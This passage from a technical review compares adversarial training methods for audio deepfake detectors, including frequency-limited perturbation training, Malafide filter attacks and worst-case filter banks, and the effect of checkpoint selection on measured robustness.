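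The attacks on single frequency bands are better evidence. With a budget of 0.001 on the spectral magnitudes, a two-step PGD attack confined to 6–8 kHz lowered RawNet3's accuracy on fakes from 75.9% to 12.3%. A version of RawNet3 trained with random augmentation depended less on the highest frequencies. Its accuracy on fakes fell from 94.7% to 76.7% under the same attack, to 61.3% when the attack covered 4–8 kHz, and to 42.9% when it covered all frequencies. The augmented detector, which F-SAT starts from, therefore also has weaknesses below 4 kHz.

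Detectors built on pretrained speech models may rely on high frequencies even less. In *SONAR*, Hidekel, Lifshitz and colleagues (2026) removed everything below 4 kHz from the In-the-Wild recordings and ran the filtered audio through two such detectors. They trained a linear classifier on each detector's internal representation of that audio. The EERs were 32.5% for XLSR-AASIST and 29.8% for XLSR-Mamba, compared with published EERs of 10.5% and 6.7% for the complete detectors on unfiltered recordings. The comparison is not exact, since the classifiers differ, and lossy compression may already have damaged the high frequencies in clips from the internet. Still, Hidekel and colleagues conclude that these detectors largely ignore high-frequency artefacts, which is nearly the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for RawNet3.

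Some cues may also depend on both halves of the spectrum. Hidekel and colleagues measured the correlation between energy at 0 to 4 kHz and energy at 7 to 8 kHz. It was about 0.6 in real speech and close to zero or negative in fake speech. An attacker could in principle disturb such a cue by perturbing either band, so training on high-frequency perturbations alone might not fully protect it.

### How F-SAT alters a recording

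RawNet3 takes waveforms as input, so for each batch, F-SAT has to convert the recordings into spectra, perturb the spectra and convert them back.

1. A short-time Fourier transform turns the waveform into a spectrum, with a magnitude |X| and a phase φ for each frame and frequency.
2. A mask D selects the magnitudes between 4 and 8 kHz. With 512-sample frames at 16 kHz, for example, the frequencies are 31.25 Hz apart, and the mask is 1 for numbers 128 to 256 and 0 for the rest.
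3. The program adds a perturbation δ to the selected magnitudes, restores the original phase and applies the inverse transform to get a waveform.
4. RawNet3 scores this waveform. The program computes the gradient of the loss back through the inverse transform, takes a PGD step on the selected magnitudes and clips them to the budget.
5. After the last PGD step, the program computes the loss on the original and the altered waveform and updates the detector's weights.

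The altered spectrum is

X′ = (|X| + D · δ) · e^(iφ)

where e^(iφ) carries the phase. The main experiment uses a training budget of 0.005 and two PGD steps of 0.002. For example, if the loss rises with a magnitude of 0.020 at 5 kHz, the attack raises it to 0.022 and then to 0.024. A magnitude at 2 kHz stays as it was. Two steps from the original recording can move a magnitude by at most 0.004, so training never quite uses the stated budget.

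The loss is

total loss = clean loss + 0.1 · adversarial loss

This gives the adversarial examples about 9% of the total weight, compared with 50% in Cui and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight of 0.1 after trying several values on a tenth of their data. The small weight, like the frequency mask, is a reason F-SAT might do little harm to clean accuracy.

F-SAT does not perturb phase because attacks on phase barely affected the detector's predictions. When Zhang and colleagues trained on high-frequency phase perturbations instead, accuracy on clean speech fell substantially. They suspect the model learned to recognise artefacts of the perturbation, which would not help it classify unaltered recordings.

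The training should also help against attacks computed directly on the waveform if those attacks put most of their energy into high frequencies, as Zhang and colleagues say they often do.

### The RawNet3 ablation

Zhang and colleagues trained RawNet3 on their own collection of 1.3 million recordings and tested it on fakes from seven sources not used in training. They started with the plain detector, added random augmentation (such as noise, filtering and distortion), and then added either waveform adversarial training or F-SAT.

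They report accuracy on each class and an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, here the share of recordings labelled fake that are fake, and recall, the share of fakes that the detector finds. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They do not say which class F1 refers to, but the very low scores under attack make sense only if it is fakes. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage accuracy on real and fake recordings. Both attacks use two-step white-box PGD.

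| Training | Clean | Clean F1 | Waveform attack | F1 | Spectral attack | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RawNet3 | 96.1 / 75.9 | 0.861 | 97.9 / 3.5 | 0.134 | 80.4 / 8.3 | 0.202 |
| Augmentation | 97.6 / 94.7 | 0.968 | 74.7 / 66.1 | 0.693 | 63.0 / 57.3 | 0.613 |
| Augmentation and waveform adversarial training | 94.7 / 82.5 | 0.891 | 87.1 / 12.4 | 0.211 | 66.5 / 15.2 | 0.207 |
| Augmentation and F-SAT | 97.5 / 96.4 | 0.974 | 90.2 / 88.0 | 0.910 | 93.3 / 91.5 | 0.924 |

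Augmentation accounts for nearly all of the improvement on clean recordings. It raised F1 from 0.861 to 0.968, while F-SAT added only 0.006. That gain could be chance variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that F-SAT did not reduce clean accuracy here. Augmentation also accounts for much of the improvement against waveform attacks, raising accuracy on fakes from 3.5% to 66.1% before any adversarial training.

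Compared with augmentation alone, F-SAT still raised accuracy on fakes by 22 points under the waveform attack and by 34 points under the spectral attack. On recordings with ordinary corruptions such as noise and filtering, it raised accuracy on real speech from 89.9% to 94.8% but barely changed accuracy on fakes.

The spectral results are averages over four attacks, which cover 0–8, 2–8, 4–8 and 6–8 kHz. Two of these stay within the band that F-SAT perturbs in training, which raises the average. F-SAT's accuracy was 96.5% on real speech and 95.6% on fakes under the 6–8 kHz attack, and 87.0% and 86.3% under the full-band (0–8 kHz) attack. Augmentation alone gave 38.5% and 42.9% there, so most of the benefit remained when the attacker could also change low frequencies. All these figures are for two attack steps, and accuracy drops much further with five.

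### The choice of frequency range

Zhang and colleagues also trained F-SAT on four frequency ranges, all with augmentation. The table has the same format as the one above.

| Range perturbed in training | Clean | Clean F1 | Waveform attack | F1 | Spectral attack | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 kHz | 97.7 / 81.8 | 0.898 | 97.8 / 79.5 | 0.877 | 97.0 / 75.1 | 0.862 |
| 2–8 kHz | 98.3 / 89.6 | 0.940 | 97.6 / 73.6 | 0.831 | 97.9 / 75.4 | 0.836 |
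| 4–8 kHz | 97.5 / 96.4 | 0.974 | 90.2 / 88.0 | 0.910 | 93.3 / 91.5 | 0.924 |
| 6–8 kHz | 97.1 / 97.4 | 0.952 | 91.2 / 85.0 | 0.879 | 92.3 / 89.6 | 0.907 |

Widening the range had much the same effect as a larger training budget would have in the trade-off argument. Averaged over the two classes, clean error was 2.8% for the narrowest range and 10.3% for the full one. The waveform attack raised the full-range detector's average error by only 1.1 points, to 11.4%, but raised the 4–8 kHz detector's by 7.9 points, to 10.9%. The two detectors are therefore almost equally accurate under this attack, and the main advantage of the 4–8 kHz range is on clean speech.

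The 4–8 kHz version has a clearer advantage under the spectral attacks, where its average error is 7.6%, compared with 14.0% for the full-range version. Part of that advantage comes from averaging over attacks that concentrate on high frequencies.

The full-range detector also errs mostly in one direction. It accepts nearly all real speech but misses 18% of clean fakes, so a different threshold might balance its errors better. Zhang and colleagues take the shift between the classes as further evidence that cues to fake speech lie at higher frequencies. But a change in the detector's overall tendency to label speech as real could produce the same shift, and accuracies at one threshold are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

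Some of the printed F1 scores do not match the accuracies beside them. If f is the accuracy on fakes, r is the accuracy on real speech and the classes are equally large, then

F1 = 2f / (2 + f − r)

For the 6–8 kHz version on clean recordings, this gives 1.948/2.003, or about 0.973, but the printed score is 0.952. For the 4–8 kHz version under the waveform attack, it gives 0.890, but the printed score is 0.910. Unequal classes cannot explain both differences, because a score of 0.910 would require more fakes than real recordings and a score of 0.952 would require fewer. The errors are larger for plain RawNet3 under attack. A detector that finds only 3.5% of fakes cannot have an F1 above 0.068, even if it never mislabels real speech, but the printed value is 0.134.

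The errors do not overturn the main result, since the accuracies show the same large gain from F-SAT, but they do affect the choice of frequency range. On clean speech, 4–8 kHz has a clearly better F1 than 6–8 kHz but a slightly lower accuracy. If accuracy is used instead of F1, the reason to prefer 4–8 kHz is its lower average error under attack, by 1.0 point for the waveform attack and 1.5 points for the spectral ones.

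### Why waveform training failed

Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on clean audio, but it normally helps against the kind of attack used in training. In this experiment, waveform training lowered accuracy on attacked fakes from 66.1% to 12.4%, even though the test attack also perturbed the waveform. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform perturbations disrupt most of the features that separate real from fake speech and so overburden the model. If that were a general limit, other studies should have found it too.

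Neither Kawa and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues trained only on high-frequency perturbations. Kawa and colleagues attacked the waveform, and adversarial training removed most of the error that white-box attacks caused in LCNN. RawNet3 was also one of the three detectors in their study. Wu and colleagues perturbed the whole log power spectrum and improved robustness, though only on familiar spoofing systems.

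F-SAT applied to the full 0–8 kHz range had almost the same F1 on clean speech as waveform training (0.898 and 0.891), but it detected 79.5% of fakes under the waveform attack, while waveform training detected 12.4%. Perturbing the low frequencies may therefore explain the loss on clean speech, but it does not explain why waveform training failed to make the detector robust.

The training budget is one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues list the attack settings for F-SAT but give no budget for the waveform training. If they used F-SAT's two steps of 0.002 for both, the waveform perturbations would have been up to 50 times as large in training as in the test. They measured an SNR of 58.4 dB for the test attack, so the training perturbations would have had an SNR of about 24 dB. The same scaling gives about 55 dB for F-SAT's perturbations, because a given budget allows much less change when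 applied to spectral magnitudes than when applied to the waveform. The waveform perturbations would then have had about 30 times the amplitude of F-SAT's, and training with perturbations that large could easily fail to converge.

The number of attack steps may also have differed. All three training runs lasted 15 epochs on an A100 graphics processor.

| Training | Days |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 2 |
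| Standard adversarial training | 4.5 |
| F-SAT | 8 |

F-SAT took four times as long as training without attacks. Two attack steps, a clean loss and an adversarial loss would account for this, since together they need four forward and backward passes. Standard adversarial training took only 2.25 times as long, and the Fourier transforms take too little compute to explain much of the difference. The standard training may have used a single attack step, since Zhang and colleagues say they set the number of steps to one or two. One-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, which could explain the lack of robustness.

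Neither explanation is certain, but both are more plausible than a general failure of waveform training. The experiment compares F-SAT with one waveform recipe whose settings are largely unknown. A fairer test would tune the waveform budget separately and give both methods the same number of attack steps and total computing time.

### A system from October 2026 and attacks below 4 kHz

In October 2026, Cui and colleagues adapted the idea to their Whisper-based detector. Whisper reads a log-mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands. Their method, Mel-BAP (mel-band adversarial perturbation), alters only the top 20 or so, which cover roughly 4 to 8 kHz. The attack changes Whisper's input directly, so training does not need the inverse transform that F-SAT requires. It takes five PGD steps of 0.002 within a budget of 0.01. If this budget applies after Whisper's usual scaling, in which one unit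 equals 40 dB, it allows a change of up to 0.4 dB in each band.

Cui and colleagues compared different frequency ranges on the same clean test set they used to compare different numbers of PGD steps, but with the smaller of their two Whisper models.

| Range perturbed in training | Clean EER (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
| 0–4 kHz | 1.28 |
| 0–8 kHz | 1.15 |
| 4–8 kHz | 0.91 |

As in the RawNet3 experiments, the high band gave a better clean result than the full range. The difference of 0.24 points is about 90 of the 37,854 real recordings. Perturbing the full range did not harm clean accuracy here, but it lowered the augmented RawNet3's accuracy on fakes by about 13 points. The frozen Whisper encoder or the small perturbation budget may have limited the damage. Cui and colleagues do not report errors under attack for the different ranges, so it is unclear whether training on the high band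 makes the detector more or less robust.

Ordinary augmentation also had different effects in the two studies. For RawNet3, it brought most of the gain on clean speech. For Whisper, training on noise and on changes of speed and volume raised the clean EER from 1.19% to 2.33%. It even raised the error on recordings with the same kinds of distortion, from 3.57% to 4.68%, while Mel-BAP lowered it to 2.44%. The apparent benefit of band-limited training therefore depends heavily on the augmentation it is compared with.

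If training perturbs only high frequencies, an attacker can move the perturbation below 4 kHz. Cui and colleagues tested this attack on an undefended Whisper detector and on their full system, which combines Mel-BAP with a module that compresses Whisper's representation by an amount that depends on the recording. The figures are EERs in per cent.

| Attack | Budget | Undefended detector | Full system |
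|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| Standard PGD | 0.002, L∞ | 11.42 | 3.81 |
| C&W | 2.0, L2 | 15.85 | 5.24 |
| PGD on 0–4 kHz only | 0.005, L∞ | 22.10 | 7.93 |

The full system had about a third of the undefended detector's error under every attack, including the one that avoided the band perturbed in training. The weakness below 4 kHz is therefore less serious than one might fear. The undefended detector's EER rose to 22.1% even though the attacker left the high frequencies untouched, so low-frequency cues are vulnerable to attack, at least in this detector.

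Some of the protection may come from the compression module rather than Mel-BAP, because the undefended detector lacks both. On clean recordings, adding the module to Mel-BAP lowered the EER from 0.91% to 0.53%. Testing each without the other under the same low-frequency attack would separate their effects.

At the same budget, the best attack on all frequencies must do at least as much harm as the low-frequency attack. Cui and colleagues ran standard PGD only at 0.002, so the table does not show how much worse a full-band attack at 0.005 would be. On the other hand, their attacker changes the spectrogram directly and never has to convert it back into sound, a step that could weaken the perturbation.

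### Filtering and denoising the input

A simpler response to vulnerable frequencies is to remove them. In *On the Defense of Spoofing Countermeasures Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen-Vu, Doan and colleagues (2023) tried to counter FGSM and PGD with a band-pass filter, which keeps only the frequencies between two limits, and a denoising method called VisuShrink. VisuShrink splits the signal into wavelets (short wave patterns of different lengths), estimates the noise level and removes components below a threshold. For noise with standard deviation σ and a signal of n samples, the threshold is σ√(2 ln n), or about 4.7σ for 64,000 samples.

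A filter can remove only the part of a perturbation that lies outside the frequency range it keeps. Ecosyste.ms' *AdvDefenseCM*, a catalogue page for the study's code, mentions an earlier defence for speech recognition that kept 300 to 5,000 Hz. If a perturbation had equal energy at all frequencies up to 8 kHz, this filter would remove 41% of that energy and make the perturbation only 2.3 dB quieter. The filter would work much better against a perturbation concentrated above 5 kHz, but an adaptive attacker could keep the perturbation between 300 and 5,000 Hz.

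Filtering also removes evidence that the detector could use. Zhang and colleagues reject low-pass filtering because, they argue, low frequencies alone do not contain enough information for an effective detector. Low-pass filtering was among the most damaging changes in their corruption tests, which fits this view. The most damaging was aliasing, which removes high frequencies and adds distortion. But the loss may be worthwhile when the high frequencies are unreliable. In *Low Pass Filtering and Bandwidth Extension for Robust Anti-spoofing Countermeasure*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that giving detectors only the low-frequency bands reduced the harm done by codecs, though codec distortions are not designed to mislead a detector.

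Denoising involves a similar compromise. Kayhan and Yan point out that weak processing may leave the adversarial perturbation effective, while strong processing may erase the faint traces that identify a fake. Their defence therefore first cleans each recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes. It passes on the original recording if the change is small and applies much stronger cleaning if the change is large. F-SAT does not require choosing a processing strength for each recording, because the detector still receives the whole signal and has learned during training how much to rely on the high frequencies.

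## Training on worst-case filters instead of added noise

F-SAT and Mel-BAP restrict an added perturbation to high frequencies. In November 2026, Alavi replaced added perturbations with filters, because an attacker can get fake speech past a detector by filtering it, without adding any noise. The method adjusts filters to mislead the detector and trains the detector on them. In a preregistered study, this protected better against filter attacks than training on random filters did. In a later validation study, however, the standard detector was about as robust without any filter training when Alavi chose an earlier checkpoint.

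### How Malafide works

Panariello and colleagues call their filter attack Malafide. FGSM and PGD compute a separate change for every recording, whereas a Malafide attacker computes one filter and applies it to many fakes. Each filtered sample is

x̃[t] = x[t] + Σ v[j] · x[t − j], summed over all j ≠ 0

The weights v[j] are the same at every moment and in every recording, so the filter raises some frequencies and lowers others by fixed amounts, like an equaliser. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes this as removing the signatures of a particular speech generator, which a detector may rely on too heavily.

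To find the weights, the attacker starts from random values, filters a batch of fakes and computes how the detector's bona fide scores depend on each weight. The attacker then adjusts the weights to raise the scores, resets the current sample's weight to 1 so that the speech still comes through, and repeats the process with the next batch. A 257-weight filter has 256 free numbers, compared with 64,000 for a four-second waveform perturbation. The finished filter works on new recordings of any length, and an attacker can apply it during a live call.

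The random starting filter is already a substantial change. Panariello and colleagues draw each of the L weights uniformly between −√(3/L) and √(3/L), so each weight has a variance of 1/L and the squared weights add up to about 1 at any filter length. Alavi uses this sum as the energy measure for training budgets, and the attack starts at about four times the smallest budget. A longer filter spreads the same energy over more time, which may partly explain why long filters add audible reverberation.

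Panariello and colleagues learned a separate filter for each of the 13 spoofing systems in the test set of ASVspoof 2019 LA. They learned the filters on half of the fakes and tested them on the other half. The table gives the highest EER, in per cent, over seven filter lengths.

| Filter learned on | AASIST | RawNet2 | XLSR-AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.71 | 3.29 | 1.01 |
| AASIST | 13.87 | 23.93 | 3.63 |
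| RawNet2 | 2.35 | 21.95 | 1.83 |
| XLSR-AASIST | 0.23 | 12.00 | 12.30 |

Every detector was vulnerable to filters learned on itself, but the filters transferred unevenly to other detectors. Fakes passed through filters learned on XLSR-AASIST were easier for AASIST to detect than unfiltered fakes. RawNet2 had its highest error under a filter learned on AASIST, so the search on RawNet2 itself must have missed a more harmful filter. The search also seems to have missed a more harmful filter at 4,097 weights. A filter that long can reproduce any shorter one by setting the extra weights to zero, yet AASIST's EER was 6.6% with 4,097 weights and 13.9% with 513. An error rate under Malafide is therefore a lower bound on the error the best filter could cause.

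ASVspoof 5 contains three sets of fakes processed with Malafide filters trained against the AASIST detector. According to Wang and colleagues, adding the filter to one text-to-speech system substantially raised the detection cost for entries trained only on the challenge's own data. Entries built on pretrained speech models also did worse on adversarial attacks overall, but by a much smaller margin. Later results vary. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) lists all three sets among the attacks that most affect its combined speaker verifier and spoofing detector, while the vendor paper *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports detecting at least 99.9% of the filtered fakes.

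These detectors were tested against ready-made filters. Alavi instead learned a new filter on each detector under test and applied it to all the fakes, regardless of which system made them. This raised the EER of a standard XLSR-AASIST from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019 LA and from 11.0% to 37.2% on In-the-Wild.

### Why a noise budget leaves filters out

A filter that adds a tenth of the previous sample to each sample raises the lowest frequencies by 0.8 dB and lowers those near 8 kHz by 0.9 dB, which would probably be hard to hear. In speech that peaks at 0.3, it can still change a sample by 0.03, which is 30 times the largest L∞ perturbation that Kawa and colleagues allowed.

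An L∞ budget that covers this filter would have to allow changes of up to 0.03 to every sample. Noise of that strength is only about 4 dB quieter than speech with an RMS of 0.05. The detector would have to learn to withstand loud hiss to cover a slight change of tone, and budgets that large can ruin clean accuracy or prevent training from converging. The filter's energy is only 0.01. Alavi's smallest training budget is 25 times larger, so covering the filters in that study would take far more noise.

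Filters cannot produce most of the changes that a small noise budget allows. A filter acts the same way throughout a recording and leaves silence unchanged, while added noise can alter one syllable and leave the next untouched. Robustness to filters therefore does not imply robustness to noise either.

Experiments with ordinary distortions also suggest that protection against one distortion may not carry over to another. In *DeePen* (2025), retraining on background noise improved detection by 13.0 points on recordings with Gaussian noise but lowered it by 1.0 point on equalised recordings. Retraining on equalisation also lowered detection on equalised recordings, by 0.4 points. These distortions were not optimised against the detector, so they are a much milder test than Malafide.

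### Eight filters that train alongside the detector

Alavi's bank has eight filters, each with 257 weights and the same energy budget. Four are meant to make fake speech look real, as Malafide does, and four are meant to make real speech look fake.

For each training recording x with label y, the program picks one filter h from the bank at random and computes

Loss(θ, x, y) + Loss(θ, h∗x, y) + λ · [1 − cos(e(x), e(h∗x))]

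Here h∗x is the filtered recording and θ is the detector's weights. The last part, the consistency term, compares the embeddings e(x) and e(h∗x), each consisting of the 160 numbers that the detector computes just before its final output. If filtering leaves the embedding's direction unchanged, the cosine is 1 and the term is zero. The term's weight λ is 1 in the main experiments.

Training updates the detector's weights to lower this total and updates each filter to raise the part that depends on it. One backward pass computes the gradients for both updates. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) introduced the same alternation for image classifiers, with a single noise pattern that persists from batch to batch. Alavi replaces the noise pattern with filters.

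A batch contains only 14 recordings, so each filter alters fewer than two of them on average, and a single gradient is a poor guide to what would mislead the detector in general. The program therefore keeps a moving average m of the normalised gradients g and moves the filter's weights v a fixed distance along it:

m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g/‖g‖

v ← v + 0.05 · m/‖m‖

If the filter exceeds its energy budget, the program scales it back. A new filter starts with an energy of 0.01. If all its steps pointed the same way, it would reach an energy of 0.25 after eight steps and an energy of 1 after 18. In preliminary runs without the moving average, the filters never exceeded an energy of 0.19, even when the budget was much larger. The program also replaces each filter about every 1,000 steps to keep the bank varied.

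A detector could defeat this scheme by learning to recognise the filters. If four of them altered only fakes, for example, the detector could infer the label from their effect on the sound, much as it can from FGSM perturbations during catastrophic overfitting. Alavi therefore applies every filter to both classes, so that the choice of filter carries no information about the label, but updates each filter only on recordings from the class it targets.

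The comparison method trains on random filters, using the same filter length, energy budget and consistency term. It draws a new filter for every recording and scales it to exactly the energy budget.

### The second preregistered study

Alavi fixed the hypotheses, data and statistical tests of two studies in time-stamped files before any of their test results existed. The first study compared worst-case filters with added noise, using different energy budgets for the two methods, and found no advantage for the filters. The second used the same budgets for both methods, added five new training runs per setting and tested the models on a Malafide attack on In-the-Wild, which none of them had been tested on before.

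For every model, the attack learned its filter from 4,000 fakes in 1,500 steps. Alavi then measured the EER on the remaining 7,816 fakes with the filter applied and all the real recordings without it. The results are averages over attacks with 257 and 1,025 weights. Over ten seeds (training runs with different random starts), the EER was 28.7% for models trained on worst-case filters and 36.7% for those trained on random ones. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and negative values mean that worst-case filters did better.

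| Test | Seeds | Difference | 95% interval | Seeds with lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild, attacked | all ten | −8.02 | −10.57 to −4.78 | 9 of 10 |
| In-the-Wild, attacked | five new | −7.06 | −8.52 to −5.60 | 5 of 5 |
| 2019 LA, attacked | five new | −1.08 | −2.62 to +0.02 | 4 of 5 |
| In-the-Wild, clean | five new | +2.14 | +0.84 to +3.62 | 1 of 5 |
| Unseen codecs | five new | +0.79 | +0.52 to +1.14 | 0 of 5 |
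| 2019 LA, clean | five new | +0.94 | +0.46 to +1.26 | 0 of 5 |

On In-the-Wild, detectors trained on worst-case filters had much lower error under attack than those trained on random filters. The gain was consistent between seeds, although Alavi warns that intervals from five seeds tend to be too narrow. Lower clean error cannot explain the gain, because the detectors trained on worst-case filters had higher clean error. The attack raised their EER by 15.1 points, compared with 24.1 points for the detectors trained on random filters. On ASVspoof 2019 LA, the advantage under attack was small and might be zero. All of these detectors were trained with the consistency term. Without it, worst-case and random filters showed no reliable difference under attack on ASVspoof 2019 LA, and Alavi did not test that version on In-the-Wild.

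A detector could also score well on this test by rejecting anything that sounds filtered, since the attack alters only fakes. Alavi checked this by applying the attack filter to real speech too. The EER was then 24.7% after worst-case training and 25.5% after training on random filters. A detector that rejected all filtered audio would have done far worse.

When both real and fake speech pass through the filter, worst-case training loses nearly all of its eight-point advantage over training on random filters. A likely reason for the advantage is that the filter raises the scores of real and fake speech alike in the detector trained on random filters, so filtered fakes score higher than unfiltered real recordings. Worst-case training seems mainly to reduce this shift, rather than to help the detector find better evidence in filtered speech.

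Another possible explanation is that the bank reuses its filters for many batches, while the random method never repeats one. In a later validation study, Alavi trained detectors on eight fixed random filters. Under Malafide, with the usual choice of checkpoint, these detectors did about as well as those trained on the adaptive bank. But they did 10.3 points worse under a non-linear filter attack modelled on *Malacopula* (2024). Malacopula originally targeted speaker verifiers, and it filters powers of the waveform as well as the waveform itself. Reusing filters may therefore explain part of the protection against Malafide, but adapting them helps against a wider range of filters.

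### Comparison with noise training

The comparison between the two kinds of filter was preregistered, but few of the comparisons with the standard detector were, and those below are exploratory. The standard detector is already trained with RawBoost, an augmentation method that includes random filtering and impulsive noise. For the noise-trained detector, Alavi used one-step adversarial training with additive noise at an SNR of 30 dB, together with the same consistency term. All figures are EERs in per cent under the Malafide attack, averaged over five seeds.

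| Training | 2019 LA, attacked | In-the-Wild, attacked | 2019 LA, clean | 2021 LA, clean | Unseen codecs | In-the-Wild, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0 | 37.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| Random filters | 8.7 | 36.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 13.2 |
| Worst-case filters | 5.1 | 27.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 6.4 | 44.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 11.5 |

On ASVspoof 2019 LA, training on noise protected against filters nearly as well as training on filters did. The 5.1% for worst-case filters is also optimistic, because Alavi chose the filters' energy budgets after seeing results on this test set. With new seeds, the figure was 7.4%.

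On In-the-Wild, noise training made the detector 7.7 points more vulnerable to filters than standard training did (95% interval 1.0 to 14.3). It was 17.1 points worse than training on worst-case filters, and worse in all five seeds. Anyone testing only on ASVspoof 2019 LA would have concluded that noise training protects against filters.

Training on worst-case filters lowered the standard detector's error under attack on In-the-Wild by an average of 9.5 points. The error fell in only four of five seeds, and Alavi considers five seeds too few to call the improvement reliable (p = 0.13). The training also raised clean error by an average of 2.1 points. Given these averages, it helps overall on In-the-Wild only if more than about 18% of the fakes carry a filter made for the detector, assuming that a missed fake is equally harmful with or without a filter.

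The poor result for adversarial noise is weak evidence about noise training in general, because the baseline used one untuned setting and one-step training is sensitive to its settings. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), image classifiers trained with FGSM lost all their robustness when the step size exceeded 11/255, though stopping training before this happened preserved some of it. Alavi also ran only filter attacks on the test sets, so it is unclear whether the noise-trained detector had learned to resist even added noise. Kawa and colleagues trained on several attacks, including a multi-step one, and their method might have done better.

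Adversarial training can reduce robustness even without such a collapse. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports an experiment with only 20 training images, where the error under attack was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, both with early stopping. With many more images, adversarial training gave the lower error. ASVspoof 2019 LA has thousands of training recordings, but its fakes come from only six spoofing systems, so a detector trained on them may face a similar lack of variety.

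### Choosing the checkpoint on unfamiliar spoofing systems

In all these comparisons, Alavi kept the checkpoint with the lowest error on the ASVspoof 2019 LA development set, both clean and compressed. This rule can favour late checkpoints that have learned the peculiarities of the six spoofing systems used in training.

In the validation study, Alavi tested a different rule for choosing checkpoints, using the development part of ASVspoof 5. Alavi divided its speakers into two groups with different spoofing systems, and used the first group to choose checkpoints and the second to measure the result. The new rule averages the usual validation error, the clean error on the first group, and the error on that group under a short 200-step Malafide attack. The table gives EERs on the second group in per cent, averaged over three seeds, under the old and new rules. The filter-trained detectors have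 an energy budget of 1.

| Training | Attacked, usual rule | Attacked, new rule | Clean, usual rule | Clean, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.4 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 5.1 |
| Random filters | 33.7 | 25.2 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| Worst-case filters | 31.7 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial noise | 33.7 | 22.5 | 14.8 | 7.4 |

With the usual rule, training on worst-case filters gave an error under attack 15.7 points lower than the standard detector's. With the new rule, that gain disappeared. The standard detector's error under attack was 1.2 points lower than the filter-trained detector's, though this difference is too small over three seeds to rank the two methods under attack. Its clean error was about half that of the filter-trained detector. Noise training also lost its advantage over the standard detector.

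The standard detector's best checkpoint came after a single epoch. A plausible explanation is that XLS-R already provides features that work across many kinds of speech, and further training on six spoofing systems replaces some of them with cues that a filter can easily disturb. Filter training would then help by suppressing the same cues that early stopping keeps the detector from learning. In all four detectors, errors on clean speech fell along with errors under attack, which fits this explanation.

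*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) offers a precedent from work on images. It reports that early stopping could match nearly all the gains of newer methods over plain PGD training. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with early stopping had an error of 43.2% under attack, compared with a published 43.4% for TRADES. Alavi's result goes further because the standard detector had no adversarial training, while PGD and TRADES are both forms of it.

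The checkpoint rule did give it some adversarial information, since a third of the rule measures error under a filter attack. The experiment therefore suggests that testing a few early checkpoints against an attack may protect a detector about as well as training on that attack throughout. It does not show that a developer can ignore attacks. Alavi does not report results for a rule based only on clean error from unfamiliar systems, which would show how much the attack contributes.

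A claim that adversarial training makes a detector robust therefore needs a comparison with a standard detector whose checkpoint was chosen equally well. The preregistered study found its 8-point gain over random filters using the usual checkpoint rule, and Alavi has not yet repeated the In-the-Wild test with the new rule. Earlier gains from noise training could shrink in the same way, particularly where developers fine-tuned for many epochs on a few spoofing systems. They would not necessarily disappear, because a checkpoint that resists filters may still fail under PGD, whose perturbations are very different.

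Under the new rule, detectors trained on worst-case filters still beat those trained on random filters in all three seeds, by 5.7 points on average. On familiar spoofing systems, their error under attack also remained lower than the standard detector's, at 3.7% compared with 6.0%.

More varied training data might make the choice of checkpoint less important. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the best checkpoint of an image classifier trained without generated data came less than a quarter of the way through training. With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came at the end. For speech, the equivalent would be fakes from many more synthesis systems, since more recordings from the same six would add little variety.

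### One detector and one training corpus

All of Alavi's results come from XLSR-AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA. The checkpoint result may not carry over to AASIST or RawNet2, because they lack a pretrained speech model whose general features could be preserved by stopping after one epoch. Alavi also did not test on the ASVspoof 5 recordings that contain ready-made filters, and ran each attack only once per model.

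The checkpoint study is the least certain part because it used only three seeds and its gains may be partly specific to ASVspoof 5. The standard detector's checkpoint also came from a separate 20-epoch run, because the original runs had not saved the checkpoint needed for the new rule. Using a separate run probably made little difference, since its learning rate stayed within 6% of the usual schedule for the first three epochs.

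Training ran for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, instead of the published recipe's 100 epochs at 0.000001. With this shorter training, the standard detector's clean EER on ASVspoof 2021 LA was about twice that of the full recipe. Each epoch of the short version moves the weights roughly as far as ten epochs of the full one, so the best checkpoint in a full-length run might come around the tenth epoch. The slower training might instead change how quickly the detector becomes vulnerable.

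## How clean and attacked error change as the training budget grows

Zhang et al. and Alavi tested how error changes when the same spoofing detector is trained at several budgets, and other researchers ran similar tests on speaker recognition and bird sounds. Only some of the results look like a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, in which clean error rises and attacked error falls as the budget grows. In others, a middle budget does best, or the largest budget is worse on both clean and attacked speech.

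A sweep over training budgets can show whether robustness improves only if every model is tested against the same attack. *SORA* (2026), a study of low-compute adversarial training on CIFAR-10, compares training budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. With N-FGSM, a one-step method, clean accuracy falls steadily, from 87.4% to 79.1%, 69.4% and 61.2%. Accuracy under PGD also falls, from 66.4% to 29.2%, but the attack budget apparently rises with the training budget. The classifiers trained with larger budgets may therefore be more robust and still score lower, because they are tested against a stronger attack.

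### A speaker recognition sweep from 2021

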